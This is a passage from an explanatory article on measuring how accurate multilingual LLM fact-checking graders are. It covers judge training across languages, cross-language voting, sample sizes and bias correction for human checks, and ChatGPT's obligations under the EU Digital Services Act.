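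| Training | English test | Spanish test | Basque test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| English only | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| The language of the test only | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| All three languages | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.77 |

Training on all three languages worked best for Spanish and Basque but lowered the English result. Even then, the judges' Basque scores were typically about one point off on the five-point scale.

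A model already trained on the language had a large advantage. Latxa, a version of Llama trained on Basque, reached a correlation of 0.75 on the Basque test without any training as a judge, and 0.81 with it. Without that training, its correlation in Spanish was only 0.27, so an evaluator covering many countries might need a different judge for each language.

GPT-4o wrote the test answers to deserve particular scores, and these correlations compare the judges' scores with those intended scores, not with human ones. Zubiaga and colleagues also ran a test with human scores and a different kind of scoring task. In that test, training made the larger models worse in some cases. It improved the small models, but they still did worse than large models without training.

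An evaluator is therefore better off using a strong general model unless thousands of graded local claims are available for training. No such collection exists for most countries' politics, and training a grader to score Basque text wouldn't teach it how the Basque parliament works.

Leaving the scoring instructions in English instead of translating them would save money, and one result from the study supports doing so. Judges trained with English instructions reached a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.56 for judges trained with translated ones, though results for other judges have differed.

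### Why a vote across languages can fail

*When Languages Disagree* (Fu and Lu, 2026) found that taking a majority vote across several languages can do much worse than a single judgment. Such a vote is meant to help when a judge's verdict changes with the language. The study tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from 2024, on questions paired with either a right or a wrong answer, where guessing would score 50%.

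| Test | Single judgment | Vote across languages | Fu and Lu's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect (XCOPA) | 58.6% | 49.0% | 63.4% |
| Ambiguous pronouns (Wino-X) | 67.0% | 50.4% | 72.9% |
| Ambiguous pronouns, translation version | 49.0% | 50.2% | 50.4% |
| Story endings | 74.5% | 75.3% | 78.8% |
| Reading comprehension | 62.5% | 63.7% | 63.9% |
| Exam questions | 56.2% | 57.1% | 60.3% |

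A majority vote across languages can be less accurate than the judge's strongest language alone, because wrong answers in the weaker languages can outvote a correct one. If a judge is right 80% of the time in English and 55% in each of two other languages, and its errors are independent, the majority will be right only 70% of the time. The judge in this study also made its own translations, so bad translations may have caused some of the wrong votes.

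Fu and Lu's "self-evolving" judge uses disagreement between languages differently. It judges the same answer in four languages and gives a reason each time. If the verdicts differ, it reads all of them with their reasons and judges again, for up to three rounds. "Self-evolving" refers only to this repeated judging, since the model isn't retrained.

The method beat the single judgment on all six tests, by 1.4 to 6.0 points. It also helped stronger models. GPT-4.1 improved from 82.8% to 85.4% on XCOPA and from 94.6% to 96.9% on story endings. A disputed answer requires a dozen or more judgments instead of one, plus the translations.

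More rounds made the verdicts more consistent across languages, but accuracy was highest with three. The judge changed its verdict about three times as often when the verdicts differed between languages, and many of those changes corrected an error, so an evaluator could use disagreement to decide which claims people should check first.

None of these tests involved searching for evidence. If the search results omit the only report on a Polish council vote, a judge that reconsiders in four languages will still lack the evidence to determine what happened.

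### How many claims should people check?

Mehrabi and colleagues conclude that evaluators should test their choice of judge and instructions in each language before using them, and should not exclude low-resource languages because of poor results. Published checks can seldom replace this testing. According to *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge*, low-resource languages made up at least half of the languages in only 8 of 33 papers on multilingual judges, and 6 of those 8 focused mainly on South Asia.

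The number of claims to check depends on how small a difference the evaluator wants to detect. To compare accuracy in two countries, the number needed from each is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The constant 7.85 is for a test with 80% power at the 5% level. Such a test detects a real difference of the chosen size four times out of five, and reports a difference that doesn't exist one time in twenty. For accuracies of 90% and 80%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200 claims.

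The table shows how quickly the cost rises for smaller differences. It uses the Japanese rate of $7.50 and nine minutes of labour per claim, though political claims may well take longer.

| Accuracies to tell apart | Claims per country | Cost per country | Labour per country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 70% | 60 | $450 | 9 hours |
| 90% and 80% | 200 | $1,500 | 30 hours |
| 90% and 85% | 680 | $5,100 | 102 hours |

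A decided claim is one on which the grader reached a verdict. If the grader's coverage is 60%, people need to check about 330 claims to get 200 decided ones. An evaluator needs only about 90 decided claims to test whether a grader falls short of a fixed 90% target, because this doesn't involve comparing two countries.

The sample has to be a random selection of the claims the grader will score in the actual study. Published fact-checks are easier to obtain, but the grader can often look up their verdicts. The claims should also come from many different conversations, because a grader that misunderstands one answer may get several of its claims wrong. If people check ten claims from each answer, and the errors within an answer have a correlation of 0.1, a sample of 200 claims gives as much information as about 105 independent ones.

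Checking for political bias takes a larger sample. If the grader passed 90% of one side's true claims and 82% of the other's, that bias could explain the whole Polish gap. Detecting it would take about 290 true claims per side. If 80% of all claims are true, people would have to check about 360 claims per side, which would cost around $5,500 in total. Lin and colleagues checked their grader only on American material, so a Polish check of this size would be worth adding.

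### Correcting the other scores

The human verdicts can also correct the grader's scores on claims that nobody checked. One method is prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It measures how far the grader's average is from the human average on the sample and adds the difference to the grader's average on all claims:

corrected share true = grader's share on all claims + (human share on the sample − grader's share on the sample).

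Suppose a grader rates 67% of 10,000 claims about a country as true. People check a random 400 of them and rate 78% as true, while the grader rated 66% of that sample as true. The grader is 12 points too low on the sample, and adding 12 points to 67% gives a corrected share of 79%.

The correction works whatever the cause of the errors. It can also handle undecided claims if the evaluator counts each as half true in the grader's average, because the human verdicts on the sampled claims will correct that guess. But it needs a random sample from the same country, so an American sample can't correct Polish scores.

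The method helps least where the grader is least accurate. In the example, if the grader had rejected 60 true claims in the sample and accepted 12 false ones, the corrected share would have a margin of error of about 4.1 points either way, the same as using only the 400 human verdicts. If the grader had rejected 20 true claims and accepted 4 false ones, the margin would be 2.5 points.

A later version of the method gives the grader's scores less weight when they match the human verdicts poorly. With the weaker grader, this version would reduce the margin of error to about 3.3 points, the same as if people had checked about 600 claims. That improvement is useful, but much smaller than if people had checked all 10,000 claims the grader scored.

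To correct a comparison between two political sides, the evaluator has to sample and correct each side separately. With 400 checked claims per side and a margin of error of 4.1 points on each, the margin on the gap between them is about 5.8 points. The Polish gap of 6.3 points would barely exceed that.

### When local experts disagree along party lines

These calculations assume that the human verdicts are right, but local experts have political views too. If everyone checking Polish claims supports the same party, the correction could replace the grader's bias with theirs. The panel should include supporters of opposing parties, who should work separately and without seeing the grader's verdict. They should also give a source for each verdict so that others can check it.

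More precise wording will remove some disagreements. "The government cut pensions" can be false if pensions are measured in nominal złoty but true once they are adjusted for inflation. Experts who disagree about this sentence may agree about both the nominal change and the inflation-adjusted one.

For the rest, an evaluator can calculate the result twice, once with each camp's verdicts. If both camps find side A's chatbot more accurate, party loyalty is an unlikely explanation. If each camp finds its own side's chatbot more accurate, the evaluator should report both results rather than average them, because the average would depend on how many experts came from each camp.

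It also helps to show how much the disputed claims could change the result. Suppose both camps agree that 80 of side A's 100 claims and 72 of side B's 100 are true, and disagree about 10 others on each side. Side A leads by 8 points on the claims both camps call true. But if all of B's disputed claims are true and all of A's are false, B leads by 82 to 80. That case is extreme, but it shows that this sample alone can't settle a small gap.

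### What should evaluators publish?

Most of the problems above don't show up in an overall accuracy score, so evaluators should publish results for each country and, in political studies, for each side. The basic figures are the shares of claims that the grader called true, false and undecided. If two chatbots each have 76% of their claims graded true, one with 4% false and 20% undecided may be much more reliable than one with 20% false and 4% undecided, but both get 76% on a score that counts only confirmed claims.

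Evaluators should report coverage and accuracy on decided claims alongside the number of claims people checked. If people checked 30 claims and the grader was right on 80% of them, the margin of error is about plus or minus 14 points. They should also report how many true claims the grader rejected and how many false ones it accepted.

A list of the most-cited sources for each country would show whether the grader relied on local newspapers, foreign agencies or one government's media. Readers also need to know the model version, the dates, the search languages and location, and which websites were blocked, if any. Providing all of this takes very little work because the grader can record it automatically.

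### ChatGPT under the EU's Digital Services Act

EU law may soon produce some information by country about the risks of ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026, the EU designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms. This designation applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet additional duties, including assessing and reducing risks to elections, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

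The act (Council of the European Union, 2022) requires these risk assessments to take account of "specific regional or linguistic aspects", including those specific to one member state. OpenAI could hardly meet this duty by testing only American election questions in English. But the act doesn't say how many languages to test or how accurate the answers must be, so a lot depends on what the Commission accepts.

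The act does require very large online platforms to report the accuracy of their automated content moderation in each official EU language. Search engines are exempt, and moderation accuracy isn't the same as the accuracy of answers. OpenAI will have to publish its number of users in each member state, along with its risk assessments and independent audits, though it can remove confidential information. The risk assessments have to appear within three months of the audit report. The first platforms the EU designated, in 2023, published theirs in late 2024, so OpenAI's may not appear before 2028.

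Researchers may get useful data sooner. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study risks such as harm to elections. They could, for example, ask which sources ChatGPT cites in answers about Slovak politics, and have Slovaks check a random sample of those answers.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the duties cover. The designation is based on its search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but ChatGPT also answers many questions without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the risk assessment should extend to the chat function as a related system. The designation is for ChatGPT, so it probably doesn't cover a grader that an evaluator builds on an OpenAI model through the API.
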